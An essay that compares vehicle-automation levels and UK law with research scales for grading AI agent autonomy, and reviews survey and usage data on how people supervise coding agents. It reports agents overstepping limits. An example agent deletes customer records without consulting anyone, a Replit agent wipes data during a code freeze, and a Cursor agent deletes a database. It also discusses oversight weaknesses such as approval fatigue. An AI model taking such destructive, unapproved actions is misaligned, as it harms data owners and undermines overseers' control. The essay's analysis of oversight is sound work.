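This definition depends on what is happening at the time, unlike a level based on design intent. A driverless taxi prototype with a test driver is Level 4 under J3016 and an autonomous test vehicle in California, but in Britain it is not travelling autonomously while the test driver is watching. On a literal reading, a Level 2 car travels autonomously if its driver falls asleep.

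That would be an absurd basis for excusing the sleeping driver, so Parliament added a separate self-driving test. To pass it, a vehicle must be designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The Level 2 car fails because its maker didn't intend it to travel autonomously, whatever its driver does. A car that is intended to be driverless also fails if its maker hasn't yet made it capable of driving itself safely and legally.

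The government assesses a vehicle for particular places and circumstances, much as J3016 ties a feature to its operational design domain. A car might therefore pass on motorways and fail in towns. "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, which ministers must set out in a statement of safety principles. The Act requires them to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, drunk or distracted.

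The Act also restricts marketing. Ministers can reserve particular words and symbols for authorized vehicles, which makes it an offence to use them in business for anything else. A separate offence covers communications likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A company could commit this second offence even if it used a name that isn't on the reserved list. As in California, the authorities would not have to prove that a customer was actually misled.

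The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of it has no effect until ministers bring it into force. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. It also began consulting on which marketing terms to protect. British courts have therefore had no chance to apply the self-driving test in a disputed case, whereas Tesla has already been through a hearing and a trial in the United States.

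Section 1(5) classifies the example agent more clearly than J3016 does, if "driving" is replaced with "running commands". For 40 minutes the software was in control and nobody was watching with a view to stepping in, so it was operating autonomously, whatever the manual required. It might not pass an equivalent of the self-driving test, however. The developer's intention is as disputable here as it is under J3016, and the deleted customer records would count heavily against the agent on capability.

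## How developers and researchers grade the autonomy of agents

AI agents have no counterpart to J3016. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the field lacks a standard way to classify an agent's autonomy, so researchers and companies have written their own scales. Most have five or six grades, from little or no autonomy to full autonomy. The middle of one scale often doesn't match the middle of another, because some scales grade the agent's software, some what the user does, and some what an organization allows.

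### Autonomy that capability unlocks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents its autonomy scale as part of a larger scheme for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks. The scheme grades a system's performance against that of people, from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" to "Superhuman". It also separates narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones.

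Six autonomy levels describe how a person and an AI system share the work. At Level 0 there is no AI. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for small tasks, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as generating code, when a person calls on it. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4 it is an expert that leads while the person guides it, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

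Morris and colleagues expect greater capability to "unlock" the higher levels of autonomy. They think a Level 2 consultant would probably require either a narrow system at the Expert grade or a general system at the Emerging grade. A general system can start at a lower grade because its abilities are uneven, and it may be very good at particular tasks even if its overall grade is modest. Level 5 would probably require a general system at the Exceptional grade or above. Their example of Level 5 was an autonomous personal assistant, which they marked "not yet unlocked" in 2023.

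A system's capability limits how much autonomy it can handle, but designers and users may sensibly choose to give it less. Morris and colleagues give the example of a future in which fully self-driving cars are common but people still have reasons to use a car with no automation, such as teaching a new driver, holding a driving test or enjoying the drive.

The unlocking grades are predictions of when a way of working will succeed well enough for people to adopt it. The word "unlock" is slightly misleading, since users can leave even a weak system to run by itself. A Level 5 system must act as people want without constant oversight, and must consult them when it should. An agent that runs alone but fails to consult people when needed is therefore not at Level 5.

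### The SAE levels adapted to agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they adapt the SAE levels to grade it. They call whoever directs the agent its principal, usually one or more people. Their grades run as follows:

- **A.0:** the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** it automates a single task.
- **A.2:** it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.
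- **A.3:** it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- **A.5:** it does all tasks without oversight.

The names resemble SAE's, but the upper grades mean something different. An SAE Level 4 feature performs its own fallback without relying on a person. At A.4, the principal has to provide oversight when the agent leaves its usual circumstances or behaves strangely, which is closer to the person's job at SAE Level 3. A reader who equates A.4 with SAE Level 4 would wrongly conclude that nobody needs to stand by.

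Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the autonomy of a Waymo car at A.4 and of the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2. They give A.3 both to AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as a web browser. AlphaGo can only win or lose a game, whereas Claude can change things on other people's computers, so the shared grade is of very little use for judging risk. They therefore grade efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality separately. For efficacy, graded from 0 to 5, AlphaGo gets 1 and Claude gets 3. They also recommend regrading an agent when its tools or deployment change.

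Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) sets out another scale from L0 to L5. An L3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, and an L4 agent has continuous autonomy that a person can override. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves. It rates them at only L2 because they could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. On this reading, an L3 agent must monitor its own limits and start the handover itself, so an agent that gets stuck and waits does not qualify. A user cannot raise an agent to L3 by giving it more permissions or leaving it alone for longer.

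### Control passing from people to the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grade how much of a program its AI model controls. At the lowest level, a "simple processor", the program only displays what the model produces. In a "router", the model picks which of several paths the program takes. At the "tool call" level, the model chooses a function and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and whether to continue, but can use only functions that people have written. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

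Each step up the scale takes some control away from people. Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, news reports and product marketing, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Security is one reason they oppose agents at the top level, which can write their own code and so create security holes that their developers did not foresee. At lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders.

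"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

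The analysis of each value is careful, but it rests on reasoning and examples rather than a comparison of harm at different levels of autonomy. It also lists more assistance and, if the system is accurate, more efficiency as benefits of greater autonomy. "No clear benefit" must therefore mean that the last step in autonomy adds no benefit that justifies its risks. That is hard to accept for coding agents, which are useful largely because they write code and run it to see whether it works.

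Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from live systems, would arguably stay within such constraints and so be exempt from the objection. The dispute would then be about how well the constraints hold, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent could find a way around them.

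Some researchers support full autonomy because they think complete agents would help explain human intelligence, or because they think AGI would be inherently fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI if anybody builds it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also call full autonomy undesirable, but they allow an exception for a system with contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend.

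### The user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role its design leaves to the user. To show that capability need not change from one level to the next, they imagine an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and shares a computer with the user. At each level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

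At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes a report when asked, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data. It takes no action that the user hasn't requested or approved.

At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read and summarize reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses datasets. If the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells the user, who might decide to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

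At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and work, but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit its output. In the example, the user thinks it is too early to plan any data analysis and has to ask the agent to remove that step.

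At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments and chooses the datasets itself. It interrupts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or approval for a consequential step. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a bullet-pointed format it has already chosen, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Feng and colleagues warn that bored users may approve whatever they see.

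At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the original request into a finished report, with code and charts, and works around obstacles on its own. The user can read a log of the agent's activity, but the only control is an emergency off-switch, so the user cannot answer a question, supply a password or correct the agent's course.

Under this strict definition, an agent that lets its user send one correction halfway through is not at Level 5, even if the user never sends it. A developer could move an agent from Level 4 to Level 5 by removing ways for the user to step in, without making it any better at research. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified in closed environments, and for material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

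Feng and colleagues also rated real systems as they stood in June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research and Replit's agent at Level 3, the coding agent Devin at Level 4, and the research systems Voyager and The AI Scientist at Level 5. A month later, a Replit agent wiped Jason Lemkin's data during his code freeze. The scale describes how the developer designed the agent to involve its user, so a middle level doesn't guarantee that the agent will consult the user at the right moment or follow the answer.

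Staufer and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' scale to classify the agents in their index, and Liu and colleagues used it to rate risk. Liu and colleagues' summary says a Level 5 user can only monitor the agent, which leaves out the off-switch. Feng and colleagues require that switch, so an agent with neither a switch nor any other way to step in has no proper place on their scale. They also suggest using the levels when testing and certifying agents.

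### Permission and the power to revise

Zheng and colleagues praise Feng's scale for being clear about human roles, but object that it gives an organization no procedure for judging what an agent can do or how much harm its mistakes could do. Their framework has one scale for capability, C1 to C5, and another for permission, A1 to A5, which is unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "A" grades.

The capability scale ranges from simple pattern recognition at C1 to agents able to run whole operations at C5. On the permission scale, a person does the task at A1 and uses the agent for parts of it. At A2 the agent only gives advice. At A3 it acts, but either a person approves the action, the agent can reverse it, or the organization has another way to limit the damage. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance and stop supervising individual steps. At A5 they set only the policies.

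Capability sets the upper limit on permission, and the organization then lowers the permission until it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign. ExxonMobil's data engineering agent has C4 capability but only A3 permission, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year, has C3 capability but may only give advice (A2), because a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be corrected once it is down a well.

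This framework therefore relies heavily on reversibility, which depends on the action. Zheng and colleagues treat a change to source code in a version-control system as reversible, because the system keeps the earlier version, but they don't treat a command to a chemical plant that way. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng's levels and adds a separate scale for an agent's operational reach, likewise argues that a person's approval determines who authorized a deletion but doesn't make the data easier to recover.

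Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, grades AI by which decisions it has the authority to change. A computer might use a neural network to decide which data to discard from its fast memory. The network makes these decisions constantly, but Tan gives it no autonomy because engineers installed it and only they can alter it. For AI that does have this authority, lower numbers on Tan's scale mean more of it. At S3 the AI adjusts settings, at S2 it rewrites the software behind a fixed design, and at S1, which Tan considers aspirational, it changes the design itself. The form is "weak" if a person or a schedule triggers the revision, and "strong" if the AI detects the need for it.

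For S2, Tan requires that every rewrite pass a verification procedure and that the system keep a tested version that doesn't depend on AI to fall back on. Tan calls S2 without verification "an incident generator". For a system to count as "AI-native", people must also keep control of its purpose and of what counts as correct. The scale suits software that maintains itself, but it fits poorly for an agent that books flights, which may do a lot without revising anything.

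### The example agent on each scale

The table shows the example agent's grades with its default settings, where it asks before each command, and with auto-approval on, as it was when the agent deleted the customer records. Some of these grades are judgement calls.

| Scale | What it grades | Default settings | Auto-approval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | How a person and an AI share the work | Level 2 | Level 4 |
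| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks done without external direction | A.2 | A.3 |
| Mirsky | Independence, including knowing when to hand over | L2 | L2 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls in the program | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the agent can do | C3 or C4 | C3 or C4 |
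| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the organization allows | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| Tan | Which decisions the AI may revise | No grade | Weak S2 at most |

Three rows do not change with the setting. Zheng's capability grade stays the same because auto-approval doesn't make the agent more capable. Zheng's examples place coding tools at both C3 and C4, depending on how advanced they are. On Mirsky's scale, the agent stays at L2 because it didn't recognize that it should hand over control before deleting a client's records.

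The agent ranks at the top of Mitchell's scale in both columns because it writes and runs new code. The agent's developer could object that a user who approves every command is still in control, which would make the agent semi-autonomous by default. The paper's text supports that objection, but its table of levels has no row for a model that writes code but waits for permission to run it.

The agent's level changes most on Feng's scale. The default setting fits Level 1 because the user approves every action, although the agent does more of the planning than Level 1 normally allows. With auto-approval, the agent is at Level 4, provided that it still contacts the user when it gets stuck and the user can still step in. It would reach Level 5 only if the user could do nothing except switch it off. However, Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the developer designed the agent to operate,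 which creates the same difficulty as J3016's reliance on design intent. If the manual's instruction to review every change determines how the agent was designed to operate, the agent was at Level 1 throughout and the user was misusing it. But the developer also built the auto-approval setting, which is strong evidence that the agent was designed to run at Level 4 too.

Permission has two entries because of the same conflict. If the manual represents what the firm allows, the agent had A3 permission and exceeded it. If the user had the authority to change the setting, the firm had in effect granted A4, probably without first doing the risk assessment that Zheng and colleagues require.

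On Morris's scale, the agent is a Level 2 consultant by default, like their example of a model that generates code on request. With auto-approval it leads the work, as at Level 4, but it falls short of Level 5 because it failed to consult anyone about the deletion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude A.3 for carrying out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, which suggests the same grade for this agent. The fit is imperfect, because an A.3 agent relies on its principal for critical decisions and the example agent made one alone.

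With its default settings, the agent gets no grade on Tan's scale, because a person has to approve each change. With auto-approval, the agent can rewrite the firm's software when the user asks, which is the weak form of S2. It qualifies for that grade only if the firm verifies the changes and keeps an earlier version it can restore. Deleting the records was the most harmful thing the agent did, but it doesn't affect the grade because it didn't revise the software.

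The advertisement's word "autonomous" is therefore accurate on Mitchell's scale before the user changes anything, but badly misleading on Feng's. A developer who quoted a level without naming the scale could choose whichever scale supported its claim.

### How far the driving analogy holds

Tan makes the best case for borrowing from SAE. The driving levels grade which decisions a machine makes, within what limits, and who deals with failure, without measuring its intelligence. Tan also thinks the car industry's experience with SAE Level 2 applies to software. People come to trust a system that usually works, and they stop watching it before it is ready to be left alone. Tan offers no measurements for this, but the surveys of Autopilot and Super Cruise users are consistent with it, since many of those users treated their cars as self-driving.

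The analogy is also weaker because SAE's grades all refer to a single task, driving, which the standard defines in detail. A general agent has no such task. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares people's dealings with automated vehicles and with AI agents, describes an agent as a general-purpose model combined with software for reasoning, memory and tool use. Such an agent might rename a file one minute and alter a payroll system the next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an A.4 system can do "all tasks" in certain circumstances, but it is unclear which tasks they mean.

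Agents also rarely come with a stated operational design domain. A developer could write one, such as "only on test databases with a backup less than a day old", and enforce it by withholding access to everything else. Tan's equivalent is a set of limits that people own and the AI may not change. Stating a domain would repair this part of the analogy, but it takes work for each deployment because the developer of a general agent doesn't know what systems its customers have.

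Fallback is harder to copy from cars. A car that stops on the road shoulder is usually safer than one that keeps driving without a working sensor, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Stopping after a deletion doesn't restore the records. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book with no measured results, Goujon (2026) would require every autonomous act to be reversible. This would make fallback possible by ruling out many useful actions, such as sending an email. Tan's fallback, a return to the earlier software, works only if the new version hasn't corrupted any data.

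Users can also change an agent's mode with one setting. J3016 partly addresses this by assigning a level to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, and a developer could likewise state a level for each of an agent's modes. But a carmaker designs each feature for its level. Defeating the attention camera in a Level 2 car doesn't make it a Level 4 car, because it still can't handle its own failures. Similarly, auto-approval removes the supervisor without making the agent any more able to work without one, yet it raises the agent's grade on several scales.

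*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects levels, arguing that autonomy is a difference in a system's architecture and that laws are wrong to treat it as a matter of degree. The example agent does not fit that view well, since its architecture is the same in both columns of the table and only the supervision differs. A law based on architecture alone would treat the agent the same whether or not anyone was supervising it.

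Defenders of the scales can accept most of these differences and still argue that a level establishes who must act when something goes wrong. Tan considers this the real boundary between SAE Levels 3 and 4, where responsibility for fallback passes from the person to the machine. This is a good reason to prefer some agent scales to others. Feng's scale is fairly clear about who must act, since the user resolves obstacles at Level 4 and the agent does at Level 5. Zheng and colleagues trace failures at A3 to actions that a supervisor could have stopped, and failures at A4 to the people who set the goals and limits. They also cite a scale by Soder and colleagues that deals with liability. Mitchell's levels identify who controls the program but not who must respond to a failure, and Morris's describe the division of work only while it is going well.

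Even on the clearer scales, the user can respond to a failure only after somebody notices it. A Level 4 user under Feng's scheme waits for the agent to report an obstacle or ask for approval. Tan argues that recognizing the limits of one's competence is harder than being competent, and *Agents of Chaos* found its agents unreliable at recognizing those limits. If the example agent met no obstacle during its 40 minutes, it had nothing to report, and its user had no cue to act until somebody found that the records were gone.

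## How users judge an agent's autonomy in practice

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their pilot used Feng and colleagues' five user roles to ask about autonomy, but participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

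Most users probably never see a formal scale of autonomy. They judge an agent by whether they can leave it running, how often it stops to ask, how often they must step in, and whether they can undo what it did. Users can observe each of these, unlike design intent, and each can serve as a rough definition of autonomy. But these definitions can conflict when applied to the same agent.

### Leaving it running

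For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from two sources. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, covers thousands of customers, but there Anthropic could examine only individual actions, such as running a command, and couldn't link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it, and Anthropic checked the results against internal data where it could.

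Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests the decline came because a rapidly growing user base brought in different kinds of work, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

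Both figures describe Claude Code in the same months, so a writer can make it look closely supervised or highly independent by choosing which one to cite. Anthropic emphasizes the longest turns because they come from the most ambitious uses. Those turns are a reasonable guide to where the product is heading, but in ordinary use the agent works for less than a minute at a time.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so greater capability can't fully explain the growth. Users may also have learned to trust the agent and tried harder tasks with it, and the product was improving. Another reason is that, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025,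 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest turns are also much shorter than the nearly five-hour time horizon that outside testers estimated for one of Anthropic's models, though Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable.

The smooth growth is good evidence that users' habits matter as well as capability, but weaker evidence that users could safely give models more freedom. Anthropic's staff presumably know the product better than most customers, and the five-hour estimate is for tasks that the model completes only half the time. Some of the overhang may be sensible caution. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits when customers let them run longer.

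Anthropic's data alone can't establish how users judge an agent's autonomy, because people may use agents built on other models differently. Nearly half of the API actions were in software engineering, where users find it easier to trust an agent because they can test its work. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone at a customer's company reviewed the results later.

Running time doesn't measure the quality of an agent's work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 coding sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final saved changes. An agent could run for an hour and produce mostly code that its user throws away.

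Running time also doesn't show who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, with about five in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than of coding, so an accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even without ever having used the programming language. The same agent therefore does more on its own for a user who can explain the job well.

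### Stopping to ask

An agent seems more autonomous the less often it asks the user for anything. Claude Code may stop because its settings require approval or because the model decides it needs something from the user. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), request credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

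Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Counting the questions doesn't show whether they were necessary or well timed. By that count, an agent that never asks because it doesn't recognize its own limits is more autonomous than one that asks when a task is beyond its ability. Mirsky's scale, which gives credit for knowing when to hand over, would rank the second agent higher.

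Users seem to care more about which questions an agent asks than how many. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting an agent's autonomy as it works, also draws on a survey of developers. Those developers did not want a uniform level of control, and they reported that agents often checked in at inconvenient times and for unclear reasons.

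### Stepping in

Users can also count how often they have to interrupt the agent. According to Anthropic, people with around 10 Claude Code sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Full auto-approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by the 750th session. With experienced users, the agent is therefore more autonomous as measured by auto-approval but less autonomous as measured by interruptions. Both rates can rise together because someone who approves each step before the agent takes it has little need to interrupt.

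Users may interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues' respondents mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

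A low count of interventions is also ambiguous, because the user may never have had the chance to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, has a category for failures that are visible but leave no time to act. One of its examples is the Cursor agent's deletion of PocketOS's database. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but nobody can interrupt a nine-second deletion in time. The only protection in that case is to require approval beforehand or withhold the access.

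Counting interruptions also leaves out other kinds of supervision, so a developer who never interrupts an agent may still supervise it a good deal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue when they verify the results. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more than any other supervisory task, but kept some checks for themselves, partly to maintain their understanding of the work.

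### Approval fatigue

A user who must approve every action has close control of the agent only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and described the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

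A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do look critically at some requests.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the decline is what fatigue would produce. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every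 few steps won't lead to safe behaviour.

Besides fatigue, another problem is that some prompts give people too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

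Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, including 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be reasonable. But 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files this way.

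Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission decisions. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference. They also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, since approval doesn't guarantee that the two match. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action.

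A user who approves almost every request is still an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, just as an inattentive driver is still the driver under J3016. In practice, whether the user is really acting as an approver depends on whether they would refuse a bad request. A user who approves 97% of prompts is a good approver if the other 3% include all the dangerous ones. Most of Anthropic's testers did not meet this standard. They could refuse requests but exercised very little control over the agent.

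Software may approve an agent's actions in place of the user. Since August 2026, it has done so by default in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A user who sees no prompts may therefore have an agent that nothing checks or one that software checks constantly.

### Undoing the result

Many users will leave an agent alone only if they can undo its work, even though this affects how much harm a mistake does, not how independently the agent works. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy and analysed 175 answers. Two-thirds wanted more reliable work. About a third wanted to see what the agent does and why, a similar share wanted limits on what it can do, and 19% wanted ways to contain or reverse damage. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily create "a large, silent failure".

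In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students' trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5 on average) and their wish to approve the action first was highest (4.65) when the agent emailed a professor. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. Even students who thought the agent's work was good were unhappy when it acted without showing them first, which the researchers call "delegation regret". The study is small, and only one task involved sending something to another person, so they can't tell whether the students minded that the email was irreversible or that someone else would see it.

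An "undo" command may offer less protection than it seems to. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) separates exact restoration from compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. Restoring a deleted file from an identical copy is exact restoration, while refunding a customer after a mistaken charge is compensation. To claim that an action is reversible, someone needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery method and a way to protect any work done since. If a firm restores last night's copy of its database, it may lose today's orders. No recovery method can reverse effects outside the system, such as an email that a customer has already read.

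Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its API data were irreversible, or about 8,000 of almost a million. This share doesn't show how soon anyone notices a mistake, which matters because an action that is easy to reverse at first may be very hard to reverse a month later.

### What people want from an autonomous agent

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, designed their Human Agency Scale to complement the SAE levels by starting from the person instead of the machine. Its numbers rise with human involvement:

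- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks required. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership (H3) as the level of human involvement. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks and less on about a quarter. The two groups agreed on 26.9%. Workers viewed automation positively for 46.1% of tasks, most often because it would free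 time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues present the ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but their survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who chose H3 may have wanted to stay involved, or may have thought AI wasn't good enough to work alone. Workers who chose it because they doubted AI's ability might choose a lower level now, because agents have improved a great deal since early 2025.

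In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine scenarios from different parts of life. They wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. They most wanted to hand over travel and communication tasks, and least wanted to hand over mental health and emotional support. After accounting for other factors, the researchers found that people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of it.

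Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person stays somewhat involved or makes the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a final say. Requests for help or collaboration (66.2%) or for the AI to do the task itself (48%) were far more common, and some answers included both. Participants were describing how they wanted the AI to perform the task, so some may not have thought to mention approval, but the answers are still fairly weak evidence that most people want to approve what an agent does.

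These surveys suggest that people adjust autonomy to the task, but developers' accounts of their own practice only partly support this. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Developers did give agents more freedom for testing than for planning, but some kept close control of everything and others of very little. Wu and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that many products set permissions for a whole session or project. A user who wants to approve emails but not file searches may have no convenient way to do so.

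Outside work, "autonomous" can mean that an agent makes choices of its own. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) studied people who set up AI companions that can act between conversations. One participant said greater autonomy made the companion "more like an independent personality", even if that personality was simulated. Another distinguished the schedule that started the agent from what it then chose to do, which was to search a school's website. Running time and interruptions would be poor measures of what these users value. They want the agent to choose what to do, whereas a programmer who has asked for one bug fix may be annoyed to get three other changes as well.

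### The example agent

The example agent was highly autonomous by running time, because it ran for 40 minutes and only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted that long in early 2026. The agent also looks highly autonomous by the number of questions it asked, since it consulted nobody before deleting the client's records. The user didn't interrupt it either, but nobody was watching, so the lack of interruptions isn't evidence that it could work safely alone.

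Whether the firm can undo the deletion depends on its backups rather than on the agent. If it has a recent backup that the agent couldn't access, it can recover most of the records, though perhaps not the latest changes. If the agent could also access the backups, the loss may be permanent. The user could have checked this before turning on auto-approval, when it would have been the most useful of the four tests.

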